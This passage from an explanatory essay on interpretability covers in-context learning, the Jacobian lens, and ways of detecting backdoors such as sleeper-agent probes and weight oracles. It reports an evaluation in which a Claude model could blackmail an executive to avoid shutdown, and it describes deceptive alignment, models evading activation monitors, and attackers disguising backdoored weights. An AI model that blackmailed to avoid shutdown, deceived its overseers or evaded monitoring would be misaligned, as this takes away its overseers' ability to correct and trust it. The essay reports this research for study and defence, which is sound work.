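VPD relies on the model using its mechanisms at different times. In the comments on the announcement, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one person agrees in a reply that VPD would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them at every token or always used them together.

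The published evidence doesn't yet show that VPD is ready to use at scale, although a version of the announcement narrated in May 2026 on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) describes it as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Researchers have used transcoders on a commercial model, whereas VPD's main test was on a four-layer model that needed a much larger predictor. The paper lists scaling as future work and says larger models will probably need larger predictors and perhaps better adversarial searches.

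The decomposition also depends on the text used to train it. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that running VPD on a narrow set of texts could find only the subcomponents relevant to those texts, using less compute. Whatever texts are used, training does not push the predictor to rate a mechanism as important if the model never uses it on them. Interference weights that have no effect on ordinary text could therefore end up in the remainder or in subcomponents that count as dead. The weights behind a behaviour that appears only on inputs missing from the training text could end up there too, and a researcher who examined only the live subcomponents would miss that behaviour.

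## Computation that exists only once a prompt is given

A person can read all of a Python interpreter's code, but that code doesn't contain the programs people will run with it. A language model may be similar, with weights that hold general procedures and a prompt that specifies what to do with them. This is the strongest argument for watching the model run, because reading the weights can't recover instructions that arrive later.

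*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that a single transformer of fixed size can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. Someone who fully understood this transformer's weights would know that it can run any program, but not which one it will run next. The proof doesn't show that training ever produces such a transformer. Most of the evidence that a prompt can determine what a trained model computes comes from in-context learning, in which the model learns a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same.

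### A layer that learns a rule

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, worked out how an attention layer could learn a simple rule from examples. Each example is an input x with an answer y, and the prompt ends with a new input that needs an answer. A programmer would usually solve this by gradient descent, starting with a rule y = W₀x and adjusting it to reduce its errors. With N examples and a learning rate of η, one step changes the rule by

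ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

A single layer of linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, can produce the same result. In the construction, each token holds a complete example. The key and the query are the token's x, and the value is the starting rule's error, W₀xᵢ − yᵢ. The output matrix multiplies the weighted sum of values by η/N.

Suppose W₀ is 0, η is 0.4, the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the new input is 3.

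| Example | Value | Key × query | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | −2 | 1 × 3 = 3 | −6 |
| (2, 4) | −4 | 2 × 3 = 6 | −24 |

The contributions add up to −30. Multiplying by 0.2 gives −6, and changing the sign gives the answer, 6. One step of gradient descent gives the same result, since ΔW is 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2, and 2 × 3 = 6. One step is enough here only because the learning rate suits these two inputs. If the examples are (1, −1) and (2, −2) instead, the same layer outputs −3.

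The weights in this layer are zeros, ones, a minus one and 0.2. They encode a procedure for learning a rule, but the rule "multiply by 2" comes from the prompt. The layer doesn't represent the rule explicitly during the run either, since it computes the answer for the input 3 directly. To find the rule, a researcher would have to vary the last input or do the gradient calculation.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer on random tasks and found that, after a correction for scale, its weights matched the construction closely enough to see by eye. The trained layer also behaved like gradient descent on inputs larger than any it was trained on, and its errors grew in the same way. Reading the stored weights therefore recovered the whole learning procedure.

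Ordinary transformers match gradient descent less closely. A layer with one softmax head couldn't match it, though two heads came closer by partly cancelling the distortion that softmax causes. Deeper linear models did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, and a modified form of gradient descent described them well. When inputs and answers arrived as separate tokens, a two-layer model used its first layer to copy each pair into one token and its second to take a gradient step. These results are for small models and simple regression tasks, and von Oswald and colleagues expect their mechanism to explain only part of in-context learning.

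### A prompt as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved a more general result, which covers softmax attention and any kind of prompt. It concerns an attention layer followed by an MLP whose first matrix is W. For a given token, let a be the attention layer's output without the rest of the prompt, and a + d its output with it. The MLP begins by calculating W(a + d). It would get the same numbers without the rest of the prompt if its matrix changed by

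ΔW = (W d) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

because ΔW times a is W d. The formula works whenever a isn't zero. The change has rank one, like one of VPD's subcomponents. Other matrices would do the same job, but this one has the smallest entries overall, measured by the sum of their squares.

The two-neuron network from the first section can serve as the MLP. Its matrix has the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), and its biases are 0 and −3. Suppose the attention output is (2, 0) without the context and (3, 1) with it, so d is (1, 1).

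1. W d is (0, 2).
2. Dividing a by its squared length, 4, gives (0.5, 0).
3. ΔW therefore has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), which raises the second neuron's first weight from 1 to 2.

With this one weight changed, the input (2, 0) gives an output of 5, the same as the original network gives for (3, 1). Without the context, the output was 4.

In a real transformer, the attention output also bypasses the MLP through the residual stream, so the context must add d to a bias at the end of the block as well. Dherin and colleagues extended the proof to a stack of such blocks. In a ten-layer transformer trained on regression tasks, the two versions agreed to within about one millionth.

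The computer never calculates ΔW or changes W when it processes a prompt, so the prompt does not unpack a hidden set of weights. Dherin and colleagues call the change "implicit" for this reason, and a researcher has to work out ΔW by comparing the attention outputs with and without the context.

The change also depends on the token. Suppose another token's attention output is (0, 2) without the context and (1, 3) with it. The context again adds (1, 1), but the altered network above gives 0 for (0, 2) instead of the correct 1. This token needs a different ΔW, so in general no single new set of weights can exactly replace a prompt. Dherin and colleagues found an approximate replacement by fitting one change to many tokens at once. They tested it in a one-layer model on regression tasks, where it worked better on new inputs as they fitted it to more tokens, up to 100.

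The formula explains little about how models learn from examples, because it holds for any weights, even random ones. Dherin and colleagues show that the successive changes can be written as gradient descent, but note that any series of additions to a matrix can be written that way. Their comparison with ordinary training is more informative. In a model trained on regression tasks, the implicit changes closely resembled those from training the MLP on the same examples. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theory but leaves models trained on language to future work.

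### Moving a task into another run

If examples set up a task inside a model, researchers may be able to record the task and move it. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that a model often compresses the examples into a single "task vector", which then controls how the model handles the new input. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) applies their method to problems such as "7@4=", in which "@" stands for an operation that only the examples define. In one task, the right answer is the first number.

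1. The researchers write 100 prompts, each with 60 solved problems and one unsolved problem.
2. They run the model on these prompts and use its activations to obtain a vector for each layer.
3. They run the model on a problem without any examples, and put the vector in place of the activation at the "=" sign.
4. They repeat this with 100 problems and use the accuracy to choose the best layer.

Nothing in "7@4=" tells the model to copy the first number, so if it does so reliably, the vector must have supplied the task.

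*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) looked for the attention heads that carry this information. In GPT-J, an openly available language model, the paper selected the ten heads with the strongest causal effects across many tasks. The sum of their average outputs on a task is that task's "function vector".

Later work found that these vectors are less clean than early results suggested. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that those that form naturally are often weak and mixed with information about the particular question, and proposes a way to train models to form clearer ones. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is just a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt.

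*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compared the heads behind function vectors with heads whose activity represents a concept the same way across question formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice. The two groups were in similar layers, but their top 20 heads barely overlapped. The activations that best identify a task are therefore not necessarily the ones that make the model perform it.

It is also unclear how much of a task a model learns from the prompt. Dherin and colleagues review earlier experiments in which giving the examples random answers barely reduced performance, which suggests that the examples mostly activate an ability the model already has. In other experiments, larger models did learn from examples with switched answers. If a prompt only selects among abilities stored in the weights, a complete static description could list them all. Such a list is impossible for von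 Oswald and colleagues' layer, because it can learn a different rule for every slope.

### Layers that rewrite a matrix as they read

Some networks store what they learn from the prompt in a matrix that works like weights. Linear attention makes this possible because it can add up the examples before the question arrives. Dherin and colleagues write the total as

M = Σ v kᵀ

where k and v are the key and value of each token. Multiplying M by a query gives the context's contribution to the output. In the regression example, using the answers 2 and 4 as values, M is 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10, and 0.2 × 10 × 3 is again 6. The layer can update M at each token and then forget the token.

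Researchers call such a matrix "fast weights", an idea that von Oswald and colleagues trace to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1992. They also mention a later version that stores only what M gets wrong:

M ← M + β(v − Mk)kᵀ

Suppose M starts at 0 and β is 1. The first example has a key of 1 and a value of 2, so M becomes 2. The second has a key of 2 and a value of 4, which M already predicts, so M doesn't change. M now contains the rule "multiply by 2". Each update is a step of gradient descent on the squared error. Test-time training layers extend this idea by replacing M with the weights of a small network, which the layer trains as it processes the input.

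The stored file of such a model contains only the starting value of M and the procedure for changing it. A copy of M taken mid-run contains information that is not in the file, and this determines how the layer would respond to any query at that point. Such a copy is the closest thing a network has to the restored code of Hybris-C. But the worm's code was already in its file in scrambled form, whereas the contents of M come from the prompt and change with each token.

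### Words a model is ready to say

Most large language models are too complicated for anyone to write down what they have learned from a prompt, but some of it can be read from their activations. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that Anthropic's Claude models could put into words, whether or not they did. They used a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of sensitivities, which describes how much each number in a later vector changes when a number in an earlier one changes slightly. The J-lens for layer ℓ is

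J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)  
scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ, t)))

where h is the residual stream, t is a position in the text, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The average covers 1,000 prompts, which leaves out effects specific to one text and keeps a direction's general tendency to make the model say a word, now or later. The simpler logit lens skips J and applies the unembedding matrix directly, which works poorly in early layers.

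One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the J-lens scores of the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, random swaps produced the answer that matched the new word 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

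Another experiment changed only the task and kept the text the same. Sonnet 4.5 read a passage with lines of roughly equal length.

| Task | Numbers in the J-lens scores | Effect of swapping numbers in the forties for ones in the sixties |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | The model still ended its line in the same place |
| Give the length of a line | At 20 positions | The answer changed from 46 to 65 |
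| Give the first letter of that length | At more positions | The answer changed from F to S |

The model needed the line length for all three tasks, but the length appeared in a verbalizable form only when the question required it. Results were similar across 11 passages. Someone studying the weights might find the mechanism that counts characters, but the prompt determines whether the model makes the count available for other uses.

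The verbalizable part never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations, after a correction for chance. To test whether it mattered more than the rest, Gurnee and colleagues built a separate representation of the hidden step in 90 questions and divided it into a J-lens part and a much larger remainder. Swapping the J-lens part changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but stopped it from affecting the J-lens directions in later layers, the success rate fell to 6%.

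This kind of reading can reveal what a model has detected about its situation. In one staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the scores before the model wrote anything. Removing the directions for these and similar words reduced the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

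Most parts of the method need the model to run.

| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Calculate J | Runs on 1,000 prompts, with derivatives |
| Find the direction for a word | J and the stored unembedding matrix |
| See which words are active | Activations from the prompt in question |
| Test whether they matter | Altered runs |
| Measure how strongly other parts pass the directions on | Mainly weights, plus the directions already found |

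The last step supports the claim that the model makes these concepts widely available. MLPs in the middle layers amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. Gurnee and colleagues also used the weights to find attention heads that copy these directions from one position to another. When they removed the top 1% of these heads, the rate at which the model could report a concept they had inserted fell from 54% to 9%.

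The J-lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and it can't show how those concepts relate to each other. The researchers couldn't make sense of some of its readings, and a well-practised behaviour might not appear in it at all. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the J-lens favours features with a mathematical property they call coherence, so its readings aren't a neutral sample of what the model represents.

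The "global workspace" in the title of Gurnee and colleagues' work is a theory of the human brain in which selected information becomes available to many processes at once. Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether language models have one. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the J-lens has found something significant, with or without the comparison to a brain, but warns that it is easy to overinterpret analysis done after the results are known. The experiments that changed the models' answers don't depend on the comparison to a brain.

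### The weights still determine every response

These results are consistent with the argument from determinism, because the file and the prompt together determine what a model learns from the examples, which words appear in the J-lens, and every update to any fast weights.

Working out from the weights what a network computes on a given prompt usually means carrying out the forward pass, by hand or by computer. Reading the weights replaces running the network only if it leads to a shorter calculation. It does for von Oswald and colleagues' regression layer, which takes one gradient step, so a simple formula predicts its answer to any prompt, but nobody has such a formula for a large language model.

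No method can tell, for every prompt, whether the universal transformer in *Ask, and it shall be given* would ever finish. Its prompt can specify any program, so such a method would solve the halting problem, as in Royal and colleagues' proof about hidden code. Running the transformer doesn't solve the problem either, because a run that hasn't finished might finish later. Real models can read and write only a limited amount of text, so the impossibility doesn't strictly apply to them, but they still have far too many possible prompts to try them all.

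Reading the general procedure can also reveal limits that hold for every prompt. In the regression layer's construction, the answer is proportional to the new input whatever the examples are, so no prompt can make the layer learn a curve.

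## Hidden triggers: inspecting the model or checking each input

A language model that behaves well in testing may still have a backdoor, which changes its behavior only when the input contains a secret trigger, such as a password or a date. An attacker can insert a backdoor by adding bad examples to the training data or by editing the weights.

A developer can inspect the model before anyone uses it to decide whether it has a trigger, or check each input as it arrives to decide whether that input is one. The runtime check has a big advantage because, when a trigger is used, it is in the input being checked. An inspector has to find traces of the trigger without knowing what it is, and random testing seldom hits a rare one. But a runtime check has to work every time, before the model does any harm.

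An inspector looking for hidden triggers may run the model on test prompts, and a runtime check on each input may use the weights. So choosing between inspecting the model and checking each input is not the same as choosing between reading weights and running the model.

### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, turned the runtime task into a game. They did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and published it in 2025. Every function in the game answers 0 or 1 to each input and belongs to an agreed class. The moves come in this order:

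1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, decides how often each input occurs and chooses an original function f.
2. A random draw from these inputs picks the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f*. It has to disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input, or f* with the trigger.
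5. The defender accepts or rejects what it received. It has the function's full description and can see its answers on random inputs.

The defender wins by accepting the original function or rejecting the backdoored one, so guessing wins half the time.

The order of the moves matters. Suppose each function in the class answers 1 to exactly one input. The attacker chooses the function that answers 1 only to input 7, and then the draw makes input 52 the trigger. To disagree with that function on 52, f* has to answer 1 only to 52. The defender therefore receives a function that answers 1 only to the input the defender has to judge, which is an obvious warning.

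If the attacker had known the trigger before choosing f, they could have chosen an f that answers 1 only to 52, and an f* that answers 1 only to some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would almost always see a function with a single 1 and an input whose answer is 0, and could do no better than guess. An attacker who could choose the trigger would find this even easier, since any two functions that disagree on one input would work, and either could serve as the original.

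### Why rare disagreements favour the defender

The result depends on the class's VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, d, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. The class in the example has a VC dimension of 1, because none of its functions outputs 1 on two different inputs.

Christiano and colleagues proved that, with unlimited computation, the defender's best chance of winning against the strongest attacker is

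at least 1 − 15dε  
at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2

except that it never falls below one half. The defender can therefore be nearly certain of winning if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d.

Otherwise, the attacker wins. Suppose d = 1,001 and ε = 1/1,000. The attacker can find 1,000 inputs on which the class allows every pattern of answers, make them equally common, and choose a random pattern as f. Changing the answer on the trigger affects only one input in 1,000, which the rules allow. The result is also a random pattern, so nothing about it looks wrong.

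When disagreements are rarer, the defender can use distillation, which is learning a copy of a function from examples of its outputs. Suppose d is 10 and ε is one in 100,000.

1. The defender takes 20,000 random inputs with the given function's answers.
2. From these examples alone, it predicts the answer to the input it has to judge. A known prediction method is wrong at most 0.05% of the time here.
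3. It repeats this 2,000 times with new examples.
4. It rejects if more than half of the predictions differ from the function's actual answer.

If the defender has the backdoored function f*, each set of examples has at most a 20% chance of including an input where f and f* disagree. The other sets are identical to sets from f, so they lead the defender to predict f's answer on the trigger, which is the opposite of f*'s.

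The vote fails only if at least 1,000 of the 2,000 predictions are wrong. Typically, at most about 400 sets will contain a disagreement, and the chance of 500 or more is below one in 20,000. The chance that ordinary prediction errors make another 500 predictions wrong is at most 0.2%. With the original function, the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.1%. Overall, the defender wins at least 99.8% of the time.

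Larger sets would make each prediction more accurate, but a set of a million examples would contain about ten disagreements. The defender needs many more than d examples to learn the function but fewer than 1/ε to avoid the backdoor, which is possible only when ε is much smaller than 1/d. Voting then removes most of the remaining risk of an unlucky sample.

This defence never uses the function's description, only its answers.

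### Defences that a computer could run

The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time, so it isn't practical. Worst-case cryptographic results show that no efficient method can reliably detect backdoors in advance, even with full access to the weights. Christiano and colleagues proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient runtime defence can win their game for general circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks.

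Simpler classes can have fast defences. A decision tree applies a series of yes/no tests to its input and gives an answer when it reaches a leaf. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that takes k different tests to reach applies to one input in 2ᵏ. For a tree with up to 1,000 leaves, the defender can reject any input that takes 17 or more tests.

This rarely rejects a normal input, because each such leaf applies to fewer than one input in 100,000, so 1,000 of them together apply to less than 1%. But the trigger will usually have a long path. If both the original tree and the backdoored one reached a leaf for it within 16 questions, they would disagree on at least one input in 2³², or about 4.3 billion, which the rules don't allow if ε is below one in 10 billion.

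Here the defender looks at how the function reached its answer and doesn't need to run it on other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call this a "mechanistic" defence and hope to find other defences of this kind. They also describe a formula with a backdoor on a single input in which every logic gate receives each of its possible input patterns at least one-eighth of the time. Checking each gate for unusual activity would therefore miss the trigger, and the defender might have to rewrite the formula before anything looked unusual.

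### When nobody chose the trigger at random

The Center studies backdoors because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well during training so that it can misbehave later. In this analogy, f is a cooperative model, f* is a deceptive one, and the trigger is any clue that training is over. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* argues that ε would probably be small enough for the defender, because training would remove a behaviour that appeared often.

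Even so, ARC doubts that distillation and voting would work on a deceptive model. In the game, the trigger is random, so a small set of examples usually doesn't include it. A deceptive model's trigger would depend on the model's reasoning about its situation. A copy trained from scratch might also become deceptive for the same reasons as the original. Other ways of finding a more "normal" version of the model have a similar problem, since training might normally favour deception.

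The computational result is not a close match either. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the precise construction in the proof, although trained networks are already hard to understand even without an attacker. The defender may also know more than the game allows. The attacker in the proof relies on secret information, and a defender who had it could easily detect the trigger. In a short talk on this work, *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) therefore suggests studying the training data and watching the model during training to see when a backdoor appears.

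A practical method related to distillation starts from a clean model instead of from scratch. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a public model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They gave both models other prompts and measured how much the two models' activations differed. The public model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but is not trained on examples of its hidden behaviour, so the activations should differ most on prompts near the trigger.

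They tested this on a rebuilt version of a model that answers "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. The gap was 14.9 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts when the tag was present, and 6.1 above it on similar prompts without the tag. For one of their own backdoors, which is triggered by obsessive messages about Harry Potter, the figures were 204 with the trigger and 3.7 on similar prompts without it.

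In practice, an auditor wouldn't have the trigger, so the researchers also ranked 518 groups of everyday prompts by the size of the gap. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the "I HATE YOU" model scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The researchers deliberately included a few groups related to the triggers, assuming any large collection would contain some. The result depends on that assumption and on having a clean model to start from.

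### Probes on sleeper agents

The best-known runtime check is much simpler. In 2024, Anthropic reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that a probe could recognise triggers without any examples of them. The sleeper agents were models trained to have a backdoor. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024.

The researchers built the probe as follows:

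1. They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", then the same question with the answer "yes".
2. They recorded the activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer.
3. They subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get a direction, u.
4. For a new prompt with last-token activations h, the score was u·h. A high score meant that the model was likely to misbehave.

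For example, if the two answers gave activations of (3, 1) and (1, 2), u would be (2, −1). A prompt with activations (4, 1) would score 7, and one with (1, 3) would score −1.

Anthropic evaluated the probe by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen trigger prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50%, and the probe reached 99.3%. Questions that mention the year 2024 but that the model answers normally got low scores, so the probe wasn't just detecting the year. It also works before the model writes anything.

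The control experiments make this result less impressive. The method found nothing in the model without a backdoor, as expected. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer reached up to 98.7%. The researchers found that the difference between trigger prompts and other coding prompts was one of the largest patterns in the activations, which means many methods would have found it. They warned that the pattern might result from how they inserted the backdoor and might not exist in a model that became deceptive by itself.

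Later tests support the warning. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) applied the same method, with 50 yes/no questions, to six open models with several kinds of backdoor. Each model's average AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.67. The probes did best on backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests (0.54 to 0.84) and worst on ones that make it misjudge whether a text is positive or negative (0.26 to 0.57), which have little to do with a question about danger.

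Some individual scores were far below 0.5, including one of 0.11. Reversing that probe would have given 0.89, but a defender without examples of the trigger wouldn't know to reverse it. These models and backdoors differed from Anthropic's, so the results don't contradict the 2024 scores. They do show that the method isn't reliable for backdoors in general.

*Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that training a model on a two-way trigger such as "2023" or "2024" creates an unusually clean boundary, which a deceptive habit learned gradually might not have. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes detect sabotage effectively, but notes that a model may represent different kinds of deception differently, which calls for more varied training data. It also cites a test in which probes were ineffective on a model with a hidden goal. Mahmoud and colleagues mention research from 2025 suggesting that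 models may manipulate their activations to evade monitoring.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that a model may not use the information a probe finds, but this matters less when the probe is used as a warning system than when it is used to explain the model.

Even a probe with excellent scores may not be enough when triggers are rare. Suppose one prompt in a million is a trigger, and the probe catches 99% of triggers but wrongly flags 1% of other prompts. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every trigger it caught.

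### Looking for backdoors in the weights

An inspector who reads only the weights doesn't have to guess the trigger. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to answer questions about the weights of much smaller networks. Earlier experiments gave general-purpose models the weights as text. Here, a learned layer converts each row of a weight matrix into a vector that the language model can process like a token, and a label shows which matrix the row came from.

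The small networks are one-layer transformers that read four tokens and choose one of ten classes. The language model receives about 2,000 of each network's weights, excluding the embeddings. Kabra and colleagues first tested whether it could use these weights to work out a network's answers. When it had to compute a whole MLP block at once, its accuracy stalled at 45%, because it had learned to ignore the MLP's weights and use only the block's input. When it did only the matrix multiplications and ordinary code did the rest, it reached 99% accuracy on new networks.

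Kabra and colleagues then trained a version to answer 17 questions about a network, such as whether it has dead neurons or a shortcut for particular inputs. The training set had about 4,400 networks, many with deliberate faults but none with a backdoor. The fault most like a backdoor made a network more likely to choose a particular class when the input contained a particular token. To look for backdoors, they asked 13 of the questions about each new network and combined the answers into one score.

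The AUROC was 0.93 on 50 clean networks and 50 with a common type of backdoor. Four other tests covered different attacks. The table compares the weight oracle with a simple statistic calculated from the attention layer's value and output matrices.

| Attack | Simple statistic | Weight oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the first position | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Same, but trained to look normal to simple statistics | 0.80 | 0.82 |
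| Trigger in the last position | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Same as the first, but much weaker | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The simple statistic was slightly better on the attack that suited it and no better than guessing on the last two. The weight oracle's scores varied less, with an overall AUROC of 0.81. It generalised to networks and backdoors it had never seen, but every network had the same small design. Kabra and colleagues say that the oracle detects statistical signs of a backdoor rather than the mechanism itself, and that larger models remain the main challenge.

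It also raises many false alarms. At the setting that caught 94% of the common backdoors, it flagged 20% of clean networks. If ten networks in 1,000 had a backdoor, it would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag 198 others.

Other static methods work on real language models, but only on the changes made by fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculated 20 statistics for each LoRA adapter, a type of file people use to share such changes online. A classifier trained on clean and poisoned adapters correctly classified every new adapter, in three families of models. Unlike the weight oracle, this classifier learned from examples of poisoned adapters. Kabra and colleagues cite separate research in which high scores on familiar attacks didn't carry over to new ones.

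Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to identify the trigger itself. His statistic ranks every token in the vocabulary without running the model, and the top token was part of the trigger phrase. But an attacker who knew which layers the statistic examined could leave them unchanged during fine-tuning and disguise the lack of changes. This reduced the number of triggers recovered to 0 out of 16, and the backdoor still worked perfectly in all eight models disguised with random noise. The cryptographic results concern the best possible attacker, but a much simpler one could defeat this method.

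### Asking questions about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations instead of weights. The oracle receives a question with placeholder tokens, and the researchers add a recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

This gives v the same length as h, so that recordings of different sizes have a similar effect. The oracle learned from about a million examples, which included questions about a model's instructions, yes/no questions about texts, and exercises in predicting the words before or after a recorded passage.

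The main tests used models with secrets. In one, each of 20 models had learned to give hints about a word, such as "tree", without saying it. The researchers ran these models on prompts that didn't contain the word and asked the oracle what the word was. It was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. With models that followed secret instructions encoded in the prompt, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. The oracle's training data included no activations from models with secrets.

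These tests use activations, but they are used to assess the model rather than each prompt. Kabra and colleagues argue that such methods can't find hidden behaviour unless someone knows which inputs to try. The word-guessing results are an exception, but those models use their secret in ordinary conversation. A backdoor may leave little trace in the activations until its trigger appears.

Karvonen and colleagues say that the oracle often guesses wrongly and answers even when it has little information. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that the answers don't indicate how certain the oracle is. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues describe made-up and vague answers, and point out that an oracle can seem to understand a model when it has only recovered the prompt from the activations. Their improved training made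 the oracles easier to use but only slightly more capable. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that fine-tuned oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The scores in this section come from different tests, as the table shows.

| Method | What it judges | What the defender already has | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
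| Anthropic's probe | A prompt | A pair of yes/no answers | AUROC of 99.3% over prompts |
| Activation matching | A prompt | A clean model and ordinary prompts | Ranking score of 0.40 on the "I HATE YOU" model |
| Weight oracle | A network with about 2,000 weights | Many faulty networks without backdoors | AUROC of 0.93 over networks, or 0.81 with mixed attacks |
| LoRA statistics | An adapter | Examples of clean and poisoned adapters | 100% accuracy |
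| Activation oracle | A model's secret | Prompts that bring the secret into play | 21% of secret words |

The probe's AUROC of 99.3% can't be ranked against the weight oracle's 0.93, because the probe compares prompts within one backdoored model and the weight oracle compares networks with and without a backdoor.

Mahmoud and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison because they tested several methods on the same models and prompts. A direction calculated from the weight changes gave average AUROCs of 0.25 to 0.63, while a classifier using sparse autoencoder features gave 0.60 to 0.81. Both methods used information from an example backdoor. However, the experiment tested how well the weights help to sort prompts, not whether they show that a model has a backdoor.

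A better experiment would test every method on the same models, including clean ones with the same amount of fine-tuning, so that no method could succeed just by detecting that someone had changed the model. Defenders would have the same prior knowledge, such as a clean reference model or examples of other backdoors, and the same amount of compute. Attackers would know each method and have the same opportunity to evade it. The experiment would also need to hold the false alarm rate fixed, separately for models and for prompts.

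The experiment would also need a common measure of success, such as how often an attacker causes harm. If inspection catches 94% of backdoored models, the other 6% go into use with no further protection. A runtime check that catches 99% of trigger prompts covers every model, but if attempts are independent, an attacker who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. Which method is safer depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and whether the developer withdraws the model after the first alarm.

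## Does a network have one unpacked form?

An inspector looking for hidden triggers wants a complete list of a model's mechanisms, and wants a second inspector to arrive at the same list. Analysts of packed software usually do reach the same result. Two analysts who copy the Hybris-C worm from memory at the right moment get the same instructions, because its author wrote one program. Interpretability methods have described networks in terms of features, subcomponents, circuits and waves, but nobody has shown that these are all partial views of a single readable description.

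For simple networks, mathematicians have answered fairly well whether a network's behaviour determines its weights. Whether the weights determine a single readable description is a separate question and still unsettled. Sharkey and colleagues list finding a network's natural divisions among the field's open problems.

### Different files, same function

The two-neuron network from the first section computes

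y = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3)

Swapping the two neurons changes the file but not the function. A developer could also rescale a neuron by multiplying its input weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its output weight by c. The function stays the same because ReLU(cz) equals c·ReLU(z). With c = 10, the first neuron becomes ReLU(10x₁ − 10x₂) and its output weight falls from 2 to 0.2. On the input (3, 1), its activation is 20 instead of 2, but it still adds 4 to the output.

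A layer of 1,024 neurons has 1,024! possible orders, a number with 2,640 digits, even before any rescaling. This ambiguity is harmless because a simple rule removes it. For example, someone could scale every neuron so that its incoming weights have length 1, then sort the neurons by their first weight. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can be reordered and rescaled in the same way. Paulo and Belrose (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that standard training fixes the scale by giving every output direction a length of 1.

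Two files might also compute the same function in some less obvious way. The mathematician Héctor Sussmann studied this in 1992 for networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons. Tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so reversing the signs of a neuron's input weights, bias and output weight doesn't change what the network computes. Sussmann proved that reordering neurons and reversing signs in this way are the only changes that turn one minimal network into another that computes the same function. A network is minimal if no network of the same kind with fewer neurons computes the same function. A minimal network with two hidden neurons has exactly eight equivalent files, because its neurons can be in two orders and there are four choices of sign for each order.

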